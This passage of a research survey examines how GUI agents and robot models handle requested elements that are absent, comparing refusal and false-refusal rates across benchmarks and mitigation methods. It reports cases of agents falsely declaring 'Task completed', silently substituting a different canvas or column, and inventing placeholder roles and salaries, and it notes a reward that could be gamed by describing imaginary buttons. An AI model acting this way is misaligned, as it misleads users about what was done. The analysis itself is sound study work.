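| Liu and colleagues (RISE) | 29 of 54 | about 296 of 510 (58%) | 57.6% |

The overall scores are almost identical. In the set-up where the model refused about 28 more absent targets, it also located about 27 fewer present ones. Some of those 27 were probably false refusals, although the set-ups may differ in other ways that affect accuracy, such as image size.

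The prompt is the most likely cause of the different refusal rates. The T2T tests used a prompt from Qwen's examples for operating a computer. It lists actions such as clicking, typing and waiting, but none specifically for reporting a missing element, so the closest thing to a refusal is to end the task as a failure.

VenusBench-GD shows a similar pattern. When the requests were in Chinese rather than English, Qwen3-VL-8B located more of the targets in the basic tasks (84.7% compared with 77.0%) but refused fewer requests for absent ones (55.0% compared with 63.8%). The model may be more likely to answer Chinese requests with a location whether or not the target exists, since a better understanding of Chinese should have raised both figures.

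### Measuring false refusals directly

*MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on OSWorld-G. Its system splits the task between several models. Before any of them looks for a location, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers a separate yes/no question about whether the screen has a place to carry out the instruction. If it answers "no", the system refuses.

They tried several prompts for this question. With the simplest, the model must answer only "yes" or "no". With a second, it must write its reasons first. A third also gives it rules, including one that it must answer "yes" if there is "even tiny information" that the instruction is possible. They also tried the second prompt with enlarged screenshots.

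| Prompt | Absent targets refused | Present targets falsely refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasons first | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasons first, image enlarged twofold | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasons first, image enlarged threefold | 74.1% | 6.9% |
| Reasons first, with rules | 68.5% | 3.3% |

For comparison, Kwak and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 38.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had to locate the element directly. They attribute their improvement to making the model reason before it decides. But their simplest prompt, which asks for no written reasons, already reaches 68.5%, the same as the version they chose for their system. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking whether the element is there before asking where it is. This fits the presupposition argument, although the 38.9% comes from an earlier paper whose set-up may have differed.

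Compared with the simplest prompt, reasons and rules cut false refusals from about 32 to 17 of the 510 present targets, without losing any correct refusals of absent targets.

Doubling the image size reduced both errors. Enlarging a screenshot adds no detail, but it spreads each icon over more of the patches that the vision encoder processes. If the errors came only from a tendency to answer "yes" or "no", a larger image should make little difference, or should reduce one error and increase the other. Some of the model's mistakes must therefore come from poor visual perception of the screen. The fall in false refusals, from about 50 to 27, is better evidence than the rise in correct refusals, which was only three of 54 cases.

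### The price of a refusal

As in the FineCops-Ref comparison, the right balance depends on how many requests have no target. For N requests, let a be the share with an absent target, r the share of absent targets that the model refuses, and f the share of present targets that it falsely refuses. Then:

invented clicks = N × a × (1 − r)

false refusals = N × (1 − a) × f

Suppose 5% of 1,000 requests have no target on the screen, and a model refuses 75% of those requests and 20% of the rest. It refuses about 38 of the 50 requests without a target and clicks on something anyway in the other 12. It also wrongly refuses 190 of the 950 requests with a target, so only about one in six of its refusals is right. Most users would find this infuriating, even though a 75% rejection rate would put the model above every model in the GUI-HalluBench table.

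A model that never refuses would make 50 invented clicks and no false refusals on the same requests. The cautious model prevents about 38 of those clicks but makes 190 false refusals, so it is the better choice only if an invented click does more than five times as much harm as a false refusal. That threshold would be lower if absent targets were more common. If 21% of requests had absent targets, half of the cautious model's refusals would be right.

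Kwak and colleagues' prompts do much better by the same calculation. These figures assume that their rates stay the same with 5% absent targets, and that every absent target that gets past the check leads to a click:

| Prompt | Invented clicks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 50 | 0 |
| Yes or no only | 16 | 60 |
| Reasons first | 14 | 94 |
| Reasons first, image enlarged twofold | 11 | 50 |
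| Reasons first, with rules | 16 | 31 |

The enlarged image leads to fewer invented clicks and fewer false refusals than the two prompts above it in the table. Compared with the prompt with rules, it prevents about five more invented clicks but causes 19 more false refusals, so it is worth using if an invented click is at least four times as bad as a false refusal. Kwak and colleagues chose the rules because they wanted to avoid frustrating users.

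The relative harm of wrong clicks and false refusals varies from screen to screen. A click on an empty part of a calendar does nothing, but a click on the nearest lookalike could delete a file or send a message. A false refusal might lead to one extra scroll, or it might make an agent abandon a task that it could have finished.

The share of real requests whose target isn't on the screen is unknown. It is about 60% in GUI-HalluBench, 15% in VenusBench-GD and 10% in OSWorld-G, but benchmark designers chose those proportions. GUI-HalluBench's headline score gives refusals the same weight as correct locations, so it best fits a setting where half of all requests have no target. If 5% had no target, a model that locates buttons well and seldom refuses could easily be more useful than one with a higher score.

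### How wording moves the balance

The T2T project's software turns tutorial videos into training examples by working out what the person in the video clicked and then finding that element in an earlier frame. Sometimes the element isn't in that frame, for example because a menu has closed or the page has scrolled. A model that guesses a location from the usual layout, such as by placing a close button in the top-right corner, would then add a false example to the training data, so the project needed to deal with absent targets.

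The software uses two prompts with opposite tendencies. In the first pass, Qwen3.7-Plus reports whether the target is present, where it is, and its confidence from 0 to 1. Under this prompt, it should answer "absent" only if the target is not visible anywhere. If there is a plausible match, even a small icon, it should "prefer present=true" and give its best guess.

If the model reports a location with a confidence below 0.6, a second model checks whether the target is in the part of the screenshot around that point. If the second model doesn't find it, or if the first pass found nothing, the software sends the request back to Qwen3.7-Plus with a stricter prompt. The prompt includes a warning that a menu may have closed, an instruction not to infer a location from where such an element usually is, and the statement that "false is a normal, expected answer". This time, the model also reasons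 before it answers. If it still finds no target, the software discards the click and can keep the case as an example of an absent target.

Using the strict wording only in the second pass makes sense because absent targets are much more common among the requests that reach it. Suppose the first pass were as accurate as Kwak and colleagues' prompt with rules, and 5% of 1,000 targets were absent. It would send about 34 absent targets and 31 present ones to the second pass, raising the share of absent targets from 5% to about 52%. A prompt written on the assumption that the target is absent would cause too many false refusals among all 1,000 requests, but it suits these 65.

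The two prompts show how a developer can push the same model towards one error or the other without retraining it. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the wording, because the second pass also adds reasoning. Running both prompts on OSWorld-G, with and without reasoning, would separate the two effects.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because any location that the first pass reports with a confidence of 0.6 or more skips the later checks. If the model assigns that much confidence to a nonexistent close button because there is usually one in the corner, the later checks will not correct the error.

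## What agents do when the thing they need is missing

A grounding model asked to find a missing button can only return a location or refuse. An agent in the middle of a task can also scroll, go back, pick something else, skip the step or tell the user. These extra options give it more ways to fail, and a user who sees only the result may not be able to tell which failure occurred.

The agent may treat the missing thing as present, which is an existence hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent had to sort a list in office software by a column called "Heavy shoulder", which didn't exist. The agent planned to click the column's header and chose element a265, commenting that it was assuming this number belonged to the column.

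The agent may also note that the thing is missing and use something else. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to open a 1024 × 1024 pixel canvas in a drawing app. The only square canvas on offer was 1920 × 1920. The agent noted in its trace that no option had the requested size, called the square one the closest match and clicked it. Its mistake was to change the task without asking, which is not an existence hallucination because it described the screen correctly.

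Finally, the agent may report success anyway. In another case from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent asked a colleague a question, and he replied with a question of his own. The agent ended with "Task completed: Asked Mike Chen about issue #4158." This false claim was about the state of the task, not an element on the screen, so it isn't an existence hallucination either.

Some cases are hard to classify. One agent had to sort a list by "Company eye", a column that didn't exist, and selected the real column "Company" without mentioning the difference. Zhang and colleagues say that it hallucinated the existence of "Company eye", but it read the name "Company" correctly and apparently took that column for the one it needed, which is closer to misidentifying a real element. Another agent had to order six laptops with a configuration option that the shop didn't offer. It set the quantity and clicked "Order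 Now", and the option never appeared in its trace. It may have forgotten the option or believed that the option was already set, and only the second would be an existence hallucination.

### Stopping the task at the risky moment

These failures are hard to study in complete tasks because two runs of the same agent can differ from the first few steps and may never reach the same screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* solves this by saving the agent's instruction, history and current observation at one moment. Each model then receives this snapshot and produces only the next action.

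The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of unfaithful action:

- Unfaithful to the instructions, such as pursuing a goal that the user never set.
- Unfaithful to the history, such as repeating a step that is already complete.
- Unfaithful to the observed environment, such as clicking a button that isn't there or assuming that a page has opened when it hasn't.

Existence hallucinations belong to the third kind, which also includes misread properties and misjudged states.

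To study goals that can't be achieved, Zhang and colleagues used tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software. Its designers had made some tasks impossible by adding a field or column with a random two-word name, such as "Company eye". The researchers ran agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these tasks, then read through the runs and saved the step at which an agent had finished everything possible and could see that the rest was impossible. They did this by hand because language models could not find the step reliably.

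A second group of snapshots tests whether models notice that an action has failed. The researchers took steps at which an agent switched from one chat partner to another. They replaced the observation after the switch with the one from before it, so that the switch seemed to have had no effect.

A language model, o4-mini, judged the answers. For an impossible goal, it gave 2 points if the agent recognised the problem and reported it, 1 point if the agent kept looking, for example by scrolling, and 0 points if it carried on as if the goal were possible. The published hallucination rate is the share of answers with 0 points. A second measure, the utility score, is the average number of points, apparently divided by two so that it runs from 0 to 1. Together they show how often each answer occurred:

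share that reported the problem = 2 × utility score − (1 − hallucination rate)

The middle three columns below cover impossible goals, and the last one covers failed switches:

| Model | Carried on | Kept looking | Reported the problem | Ignored a failed switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41% | 50% | 9% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% | 21% |
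| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% | 21% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 2% | 56% |

Among these models, which are now old, a low hallucination rate mostly meant that a model kept looking rather than telling the user about the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the highest hallucination rates but reported the problem more often than any other model in the table. DeepSeek's reasoning model reported it in 41% of cases, but it couldn't process the longest snapshots, so its result isn't fully comparable.

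The rates for impossible goals mix existence hallucination with other failures. An agent gets 0 points both for clicking an invented column and for skipping the impossible step, as in the laptop order. The researchers also chose the snapshots because they were likely to cause errors, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

The judge, o4-mini, also makes mistakes, so small differences between models' scores mean little. Its score matched the human score on 75.6% of 160 samples, and it identified 78.9% of the answers that deserved 0 points. When the researchers ran it again with some randomness, its scores matched the first run in 82% to 85% of cases.

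The web tasks shown in *MIRAGE-Bench* are relevant to the dispute over semantic priors because they describe each page with the text of its accessibility tree, not with a screenshot. A model that invents the "Heavy shoulder" column has either misread this long text or followed the instruction in spite of it. Its input contains no image, so even a perfect vision encoder would not have prevented the error.

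### Instructions that contradict the screen

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, ConflictGUI, from screenshots of single steps in three collections of recorded phone tasks. They had Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each instruction to contain exactly one conflict. Two people checked every rewritten instruction and corrected or discarded the bad ones. The benchmark has 2,364 normal instructions and 2,296 with a conflict.

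About half of the conflicts are within the instruction, such as "Click the BBC News icon to send an email." The other 1,174 are between the instruction and the screen, and they come in three forms:

- A wrong attribute: the instruction mentions a red app icon, but the icon is blue.
- A wrong state: the agent must add the second product to the cart, but the screen shows only one.
- Wrong content: the agent must select the item under $500, but the only item costs $842.03.

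The second product is an absent element. The red icon exists but is described incorrectly, as in many of the refusal tests for photographs. Huang and colleagues don't report separate results for each form, so their figures cover more than existence hallucination.

In every case, the correct action is to end the task as failed. The researchers also measured "false execution", which means that the agent carried out the same type of action as in the original task, for example a click. These are the results for conflicts with the screen:

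| Model | Stopped | False execution | Stopped when told to check | Stopped with full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 74.4% | 48.4% | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 70.5% | 42.2% | not applicable |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.2% | 68.4% | 42.2% | 71.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.0% | 77.2% | 23.6% | 42.8% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2.0% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 66.6% |

The same models chose the right action in 70% to 78% of cases with normal instructions, so they could operate a phone, but they almost never stopped when they should have.

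For the third column of results, the researchers added a short paragraph to the prompt telling the agent to check whether the instruction was logical and matched the screen, and to end the task if it didn't. GPT-5 then stopped in 48% of cases, up from 1%, and its success on normal instructions stayed at 76.2%. A model that couldn't detect the conflict would hardly have improved this much without also stopping more often on normal tasks, so GPT-5 must often have been able to detect it but didn't check for it or act on it. The same paragraph had little effect on UI-Venus.

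#### How the termination method works

The full method, ConflictGuard, combines this prompt with a change to the model's internal activity. It has a calibration stage and a stage during use:

1. For 300 pairs of instructions of each conflict type, the researchers record the model's hidden state, a long vector, just before it writes an action. One instruction in each pair is normal and the other has a conflict. The main direction in which the two vectors differ becomes the detector for that type of conflict.
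2. They then make the model process two prepared endings, one that ends the task as failed and one that clicks a fixed point. The main difference between these gives a second direction, v, which points from acting towards stopping.
3. During use, the program compares the current hidden state with both detectors. If either similarity exceeds a threshold, it adds v to the hidden state in several layers.

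In symbols, the last step is

h′ = h + m × α × v

where h is the hidden state, α sets the strength, and m is 1 if a detector has responded and 0 otherwise. The condition is essential. When the researchers added v to every input, Qwen3-VL-8B's success on normal instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2%, and UI-TARS's fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

With the condition in place, average success on normal instructions across five open models fell only slightly, from 75.8% to 73.2%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the method gained 58.0 percentage points on instructions that conflicted with the screen and lost 3.4 on normal ones. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the method is worth using when more than about 6% of instructions conflict with the screen. It can't help GPT-5 or Claude, because it needs access to the model's hidden states.

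A classifier given only the instructions tests whether models could have recognised the altered ones by their style. It raised the share of screen conflicts in which Qwen3-VL-8B stopped from 13.2% to only 22.3%, so the wording alone revealed fairly little.

The method also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the impossible requests in VenusBench-GD from 19.2% to 73.2%. However, the same model had refused 63.8% of the English requests in VenusBench-GD's own test, where the prompt offered a way to refuse. Much of the improvement may therefore restore an ability the model already had but didn't use when its prompt asked for phone actions.

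#### When stopping is the wrong answer

One of the paper's examples of success is questionable. The user asked UI-Venus to click a "Returns Accepted" tab, but a dialog box about resetting the search filters covered the page. The unmodified agent clicked the tab behind the dialog. With ConflictGuard, the agent wrote that it should first close the dialog by clicking "Cancel", but then ended the task as failed. It should have followed its plan, because a user would want it to close the dialog and continue.

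Judging single steps can penalize reasonable actions. If an agent has to click a red button and all visible buttons are blue, scrolling may be sensible, but the benchmark accepts only stopping.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small test with complete tasks, 50 possible and 50 impossible. In the impossible ones, the problem appeared only after several steps. The canvas of the wrong size comes from this test. Qwen3-VL-8B handled 1 of the 50 impossible tasks correctly on its own, 6 with the prompt and 18 with ConflictGuard. The published averages imply that success on the possible tasks hardly changed, from 50% to 48% with ConflictGuard. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 examples had raised the same model's result on single-step screen conflicts to 48.6%, but the fine-tuned model still handled only 1 of the 50 impossible tasks correctly, so an agent that has learned to reject a bad instruction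 at the start doesn't necessarily notice a problem that appears several steps later.

### Robots and absent objects

A click on an empty corner is usually harmless, but a robot that acts on an absent object can break things. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested language models as planners for household robots in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model received a task and a text list of the objects in the scene, and had to write down the goals that the robot should achieve. The researchers created four mismatches between task and scene:

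- They added an absent object to the task, such as a printer that the robot should avoid.
- They removed an object that the task needed.
- They replaced the names of objects in the scene with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that nothing the task needed was there.

The main measure is the share of absent objects that appear in the model's goals. In VirtualHome, these were some of the results:

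| Model | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 50.9% | 61.9% |

Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse in both cases. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that models try to complete the task by filling in what is missing, and a model that reasons for longer may find more to fill in. The rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR, where GPT-4o included 9.9% of the absent objects in unrelated scenes. BEHAVIOR's tasks state which object goes where, while a VirtualHome task such as "write an email" requires the model to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard.

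This measure also counts some outputs that are not inventions. When the task was to put books on a shelf without bumping into the absent printer, one model added the goal of not touching the printer. That goal is harmless because there is no printer to touch. Likewise, a model that writes "bucket" for a "pail" refers to the right object, although the robot's software may fail to find it under that name.

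As with *MIRAGE-Bench*, most of these errors can't come from poor vision, because the models read the scene as text. In a small test that added absent objects to the task, vision contributed to the errors, but most of them remained without it. The three VLMs tested did slightly better with a text list than with an image, and best with both. Gemma 3, for example, included 36.7% of the absent objects with an image, 33.0% with text and 24.1% with both.

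Telling a model exactly which objects it had invented helped less than one would expect. This feedback reduced the share of absent objects that Qwen-14B included in unrelated scenes from 70.7% to 42.4%.

Some models produced bad plans without inventing objects, and a benchmark that counts only invented objects would miss these errors. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, turned on the shower instead. Another, asked to pick up a cat, correctly stated that there was no cat and that the goal could not be fulfilled, but then told the robot to pick up a pair of trousers.

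#### Teaching a robot to object

The planners in *HEAL* write goals, whereas a vision-language-action model takes a camera image and outputs the robot's movements directly. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) used a method called Instruct-Verify-and-Act to train such a model to answer impossible requests in words. If the user asks it to close the blue safe and the scene contains only a jar, the model should reply, "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" If the user asks it to open the top elephant, it should say that there is no elephant and stop.

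They trained it on 800 recorded episodes for each of nine simulated tasks, with false requests mixed in. It detected all the plausible false requests and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones across the nine tasks. The text gives 97.78% for the absurd ones, but that is the average over both kinds. The original model, LLARVA, detected none.

That 0% is weaker evidence against LLARVA than it looks, because nobody had trained the model to answer in words. Like a grounding model that must return coordinates, it had no established way to reject a request. The false requests in the test also resembled those in training, so the result shows that a model can learn this behaviour, but not that it would detect a missing mug in a real kitchen.

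Learning to handle false requests doesn't seem to have made the model much worse at normal ones. The new model succeeded on 42.7% of normal requests and the original on 38.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Success at opening a drawer fell from 40% to 32%, while success at sweeping rose from 60% to 88%. The combined score can be misleading. The model never closed a jar, but it scored 50% on that task because it rejected every false request. The abstract on the conference website also gives smaller gains than the paper (58.89% instead of 97.56% for detection). The paper's table supports the larger number, and Hsieh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

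#### Later robot models

Ordinary robot models still lack this ability. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight of them with instructions that named an object or destination that was absent or couldn't be matched to anything in the scene. On average, the models still completed the original task in 64.3% of cases, compared with about 90% when the instruction was correct.

The scene was the same as in the original task, so a robot could get the same result without seeing the absent object, by ignoring the changed word and doing what it usually does in that scene. *LIBERO-PRO*, an earlier study from 2025, found a model that did nearly that. It picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket even when the instruction was "xxx". When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the model reached for the dressing's usual place and closed its gripper on air. This is the closest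 robot equivalent of clicking the corner where a back arrow usually is, but the model seems to have repeated a memorised movement, which doesn't require any belief about the object.

A robot that fails to complete an impossible task hasn't necessarily refused it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases in which a robot succeeded with the correct instruction and failed with the false one. With the false instruction, the robot still moved towards the original object about 59% to 74% as far as it had in the successful run, depending on the model, so it had usually tried the task and failed.

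A prompt that told the robots to check the request first did not help consistently. With it, the model π₀-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under false instructions, but it also succeeded 38.8 points less often under correct ones, so the prompt had disrupted the model in general. GPT-5 responded very differently to a similar prompt on phone screens, perhaps because it has had much more training in following written instructions.

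### How errors add up over a task

If an agent has a probability p of inventing an element at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one invention in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 30, this gives 26% for p = 1% and 79% for p = 5%. An error rate that looks excellent in a single-step test can therefore be a serious problem in a long task.

But the steps are not independent. Most screens contain what the agent needs, so the risk is concentrated in the few steps where something is missing. When an agent does invent an element, it may also do so again on the next screen, which often looks the same. Whatever the pattern, the share of tasks with at least one invention is

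P = n × p ÷ k

where k is the average number of inventions in the tasks that have any. At 1% per step and 30 steps, independence corresponds to k = 1.15. If an agent that invents a button typically clicks it six times before giving up, k is 6 and only 5% of tasks are affected. If no task ever has more than one invention, the share is 30%. So the same error rate per step can mean anything from a few badly stuck tasks to many with a single slip.

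*MIRAGE-Bench* provides some evidence that agents repeat failed actions. In one group of its snapshots, the agent has already repeated an action without success and should try something else. The models failed to respond properly in 21% to 59% of these cases. Repeated clicks on one spot in the agent's history apparently make another click there more likely.

A false belief can also spread to later steps. In one task, an agent had to tell two colleagues that their passwords were invalid and ask each for a new one. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but the command was malformed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on and sent Mark's details to Mike. Zhang and colleagues describe how the error could continue if Mike then sends a new password and the agent, taking it for Mark's as well, sets it for both accounts. Only the first mistake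 was about what was on the screen, and the later steps would have been reasonable if the agent had been in the right chat.

#### What the next screenshot can correct

After each action, the agent gets a new observation and can notice that something went wrong. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlooked 21% of the failed switches and Llama 3.3 70B overlooked 56%. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of inventing an element at each step, a 30-step task has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invention. If agents overlook failed clicks on invented elements as often as they overlooked the failed switches, the chance of at least one invention that goes unnoticed at the next step is about 6% for Claude and 16% for Llama. These numbers are only illustrative, because the benchmark's snapshots were difficult and consisted of text.

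Some agents made up the information they were supposed to ask a colleague for, even after realising they couldn't reach that colleague. One wrote that it would complete a project plan with placeholder roles and salaries based on industry standards.

Recovery also depends on what the wrong action did. A click on empty space leaves the screen unchanged, which is a clear sign of failure. A click that lands on another button may open an unexpected page, which the agent can notice and leave. A message to the wrong person can't be undone, even if the mistake is obvious in the next screenshot. For robots, *RationalVLA* (2025) notes that acting on a defective instruction can disturb the layout of the scene, so the next task may be harder even if its instruction is valid.

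Substitutions are the hardest to correct in this way, so a real button that is almost right is often more dangerous than an invented one. When the agent clicks the 1920 × 1920 canvas, the next screen shows a blank square canvas, just as it would after a correct click. After the laptop order, the next screen presumably shows a confirmation. An agent that checks only whether its last action worked will find that it did. To catch the error, it would have to compare the result with the original instruction, and it already treated the difference as unimportant when it made the substitution.

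If the thing is missing from the whole app, an agent that notices a failed click still has to decide when it has searched enough. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies this decision in simulated buildings, where an agent has to find an object that may not exist and can establish its absence only by exploring. With only a "not found" action added, an existing navigation model could give up too early. The equivalent on a screen is declaring the task impossible before scrolling down.

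## Training and checks that reduce invented elements

A developer can train an agent to look at the screen more carefully, or add a check that catches a false claim before the agent acts on it. Jin and colleagues tested a training method on Qwen2.5-VL, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, the agents whose failures they had sorted into eight types. They used other VLMs as judges to measure its effect, so people didn't have to read every answer.

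### Model judges

A judge receives the instruction, the screenshot, the recorded correct action and the agent's full answer. It checks whether every element mentioned in the reasoning trace is on the screen and whether the click falls inside its target, then looks for contradictions in the reasoning. It returns the name of one error type, or "CONFIRM" if it finds no serious error.

To choose the judges, the researchers labelled a set of agent answers themselves, giving each answer up to three acceptable labels. They counted a judge as correct if it returned any of these. From seven candidates, they chose Google's Gemini 3 Flash (correct 81% of the time), ByteDance's Seed-1.8 (69%) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL Plus (60%).

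For these scores, the judges had to name the type of error. When they only had to decide whether an answer contained any hallucination, the three judges were right 90%, 79% and 76% of the time. But the published precision and recall imply that about two-thirds of the labelled answers contained one, so a judge that always reported a hallucination would have been right about 67% of the time.

The labels depend partly on the judges. When several judges failed on the same case, the researchers read the judges' reasons and added the judges' label if everyone found it reasonable. This probably corrected some mistakes, but it also raised the judges' scores. The results also varied with who had labelled the cases. On the simpler question, Seed-1.8 was right 84% of the time on one researcher's cases and 62% on another's, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 90% on both.

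Each agent then answered the same queries, which the researchers had chosen because they tend to cause errors. The hallucination rate is the share of answers in which a judge found at least one of the eight error types. This rate is useful for comparing agents but doesn't show how often they hallucinate in everyday use.

### Training an agent to describe the screen first

In training, the agent learns to write its answer in a fixed order based on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of military decision-making. The agent describes the screen, works out what the task requires at this point, decides what to do and writes the action. It then checks the action against its reasoning and summarises the step for its history.

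Jin and colleagues used 9,000 samples from public datasets. In a supervised stage, the agent learned to imitate 3,000 examples with traces written by Qwen3-VL-Max, a stronger model. In a reinforcement-learning stage, it made several attempts at each of 6,000 tasks and learned from the attempts that earned more reward than the others. The reward was

R = F₁ + F₂ + T × (1 + w × P)

F₁ is 1 if the answer has all the required parts, and F₂ is 1 if the reasoning follows the order observe, orient, decide. T is 1 if the type of action, such as a click, matches the recorded solution. P is 1 if the details, such as the position of the click or the text to type, also match. The weight w is 1 for actions that need a position and 0.5 for actions such as typing. Each of these terms is otherwise 0.

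A well-formed answer with the right click earns 4 points, and one that clicks in the wrong place earns 3. If the recorded solution is the system's back command and the agent instead tries to click an arrow that isn't there, it earns only the 2 points for format. The reward therefore discourages that click. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the description of the screen is true, so an agent could describe an imaginary arrow and then use the back command without losing points. It also gives no credit for an accurate self-check, so an agent could always approve its own answer without losing points.

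All three judges found fewer hallucinations after training:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

The judges' results differ most for the untrained GUI-Owl. Its rate fell by 33 percentage points when scored by Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 16 when scored by Seed-1.8.

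The judges' error rates on the labelled set can't be used to correct these rates, because they don't apply to other sets of answers. Qwen3-VL Plus wrongly flagged about 35% of the correct answers in the labelled set, yet it flagged only 26% of all answers from the trained Qwen2.5-VL. The correct answers in the labelled set were probably harder to judge, because the researchers had deliberately kept answers that differ from the recorded solution but work equally well.

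#### How much the format contributed

The agents had received both a new format and more training, so Jin and colleagues also trained versions without the new format. These are the hallucination rates according to Gemini 3 Flash:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL | GUI-Owl | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Supervised, ordinary format | 39.2% | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| Both stages, ordinary format | 35.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
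| Supervised, new format | 29.3% | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| Both stages, new format | 25.0% | 21.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the additional training. For Qwen2.5-VL, both training stages in the ordinary format lowered the rate by 21.7 percentage points, and the new format lowered it by another 10.8. The format accounted for 29% to 42% of the total reduction, depending on the agent.

The effect is still substantial. Supervised training in the new format gave lower hallucination rates than both stages of training in the ordinary format, using a third as many samples. Some of this advantage may come from imitating Qwen3-VL-Max's detailed descriptions rather than from the order of the steps. Jin and colleagues don't report how the untrained agents perform with the new prompt, which would show how much the instructions help without training.

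The supervised stage roughly halved Qwen2.5-VL's error rate in the new format without changing the vision encoder, so many of the agent's errors could be fixed without a better encoder. This weakly supports the view that models fail to use visual information they already have, because the rate also includes errors that have little to do with vision, such as ignoring an instruction.

Training also improved other abilities, but unevenly. On AndroidControl with step-by-step instructions, UI-TARS chose the right action in 88.8% of steps, up from 66.9%. On GUI-Odyssey, another collection of recorded phone tasks, its success rate without step-by-step instructions only rose from 63.2% to 63.3%. The supervised stage in the ordinary format lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 22.6% to 17.3%, while the full method raised it to 31.3%.

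#### What the rates show about missing elements

None of these rates is for existence hallucinations alone. Jin and colleagues show the share of existence hallucinations only in a chart, and in the text they highlight other types. Qwen2.5-VL's perception errors were mostly about relations between elements, and UI-TARS most often ignored instructions. A judge also reports only the first error it finds, so an invented button later in the same answer isn't counted. The overall rate could halve even if the agent invented as many buttons as before.

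The paper shows one relevant success. On the screen without a back arrow, the trained agent recognised that there was no visible button and correctly used the system command. But one case can't show how the agent arrived at that answer. AndroidControl was part of the training data, and an agent that had learned to use the system command whenever it has to go back would do the same without looking for an arrow.

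The training samples for locating elements all ended in a click, so the agent got no practice in reporting that a target was missing. Similar training lowered refusal rates in several of the screen models described earlier. Testing the agent on OSWorld-G's 54 absent targets would show whether the new format prevents this drop.

### Looking again at the chosen spot

In Jin and colleagues' format, the agent checks its answer without receiving any new visual evidence. *LookAgain*, a system for locating elements on screens, adds an image of the place the model has chosen:

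1. The model reads the request and the screenshot, writes its reasoning and proposes a box.
2. A program draws a red dot and a ring at the centre of the box. It cuts out a patch of 512 by 512 pixels around that point and adds the patch to the model's input.
3. The model examines the patch. It can accept the location, propose another box or declare that the request doesn't apply to this screen and give a reason.
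4. If it proposes another box, the process repeats, for up to six rounds.

For the missing back arrow, the patch would show a red dot on an empty corner, which is good evidence that the arrow isn't there. But the patch can't rule out an arrow elsewhere on the screen, so the model still has to use the whole screenshot to decide whether to try another location or refuse.

This procedure helps only if the model examines the patch critically instead of seeing what it expects there. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the procedure, while an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B did worse because it changed some correct answers. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find a button showing four small blocks. It chose the neighbouring button and accepted the location without writing any reasoning. A version trained with reinforcement learning alone to check its answers did write reasons, but it wrongly claimed that the marker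 was on the correct button.

The researchers therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro demonstrate the procedure. Qwen3-VL-8B learned from about 70,000 of these demonstrations, about 600 of which ended in a refusal. It then practised on about 20,000 requests, including about 300 with absent targets. When the target was absent, the model earned the main reward only by refusing. When the target was present, it had to accept a location inside the target to earn that reward, so a false refusal did not earn it.

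| Model | OSWorld-G: absent refused | OSWorld-G: present located | VenusBench-GD: absent refused | VenusBench-GD: present located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | not reported | 56.7% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| LookAgain-8B | 57.4% | 74.7% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | not reported | 67.0% | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| LookAgain-32B | 50.0% | 78.4% | 69.6% | 71.3% |

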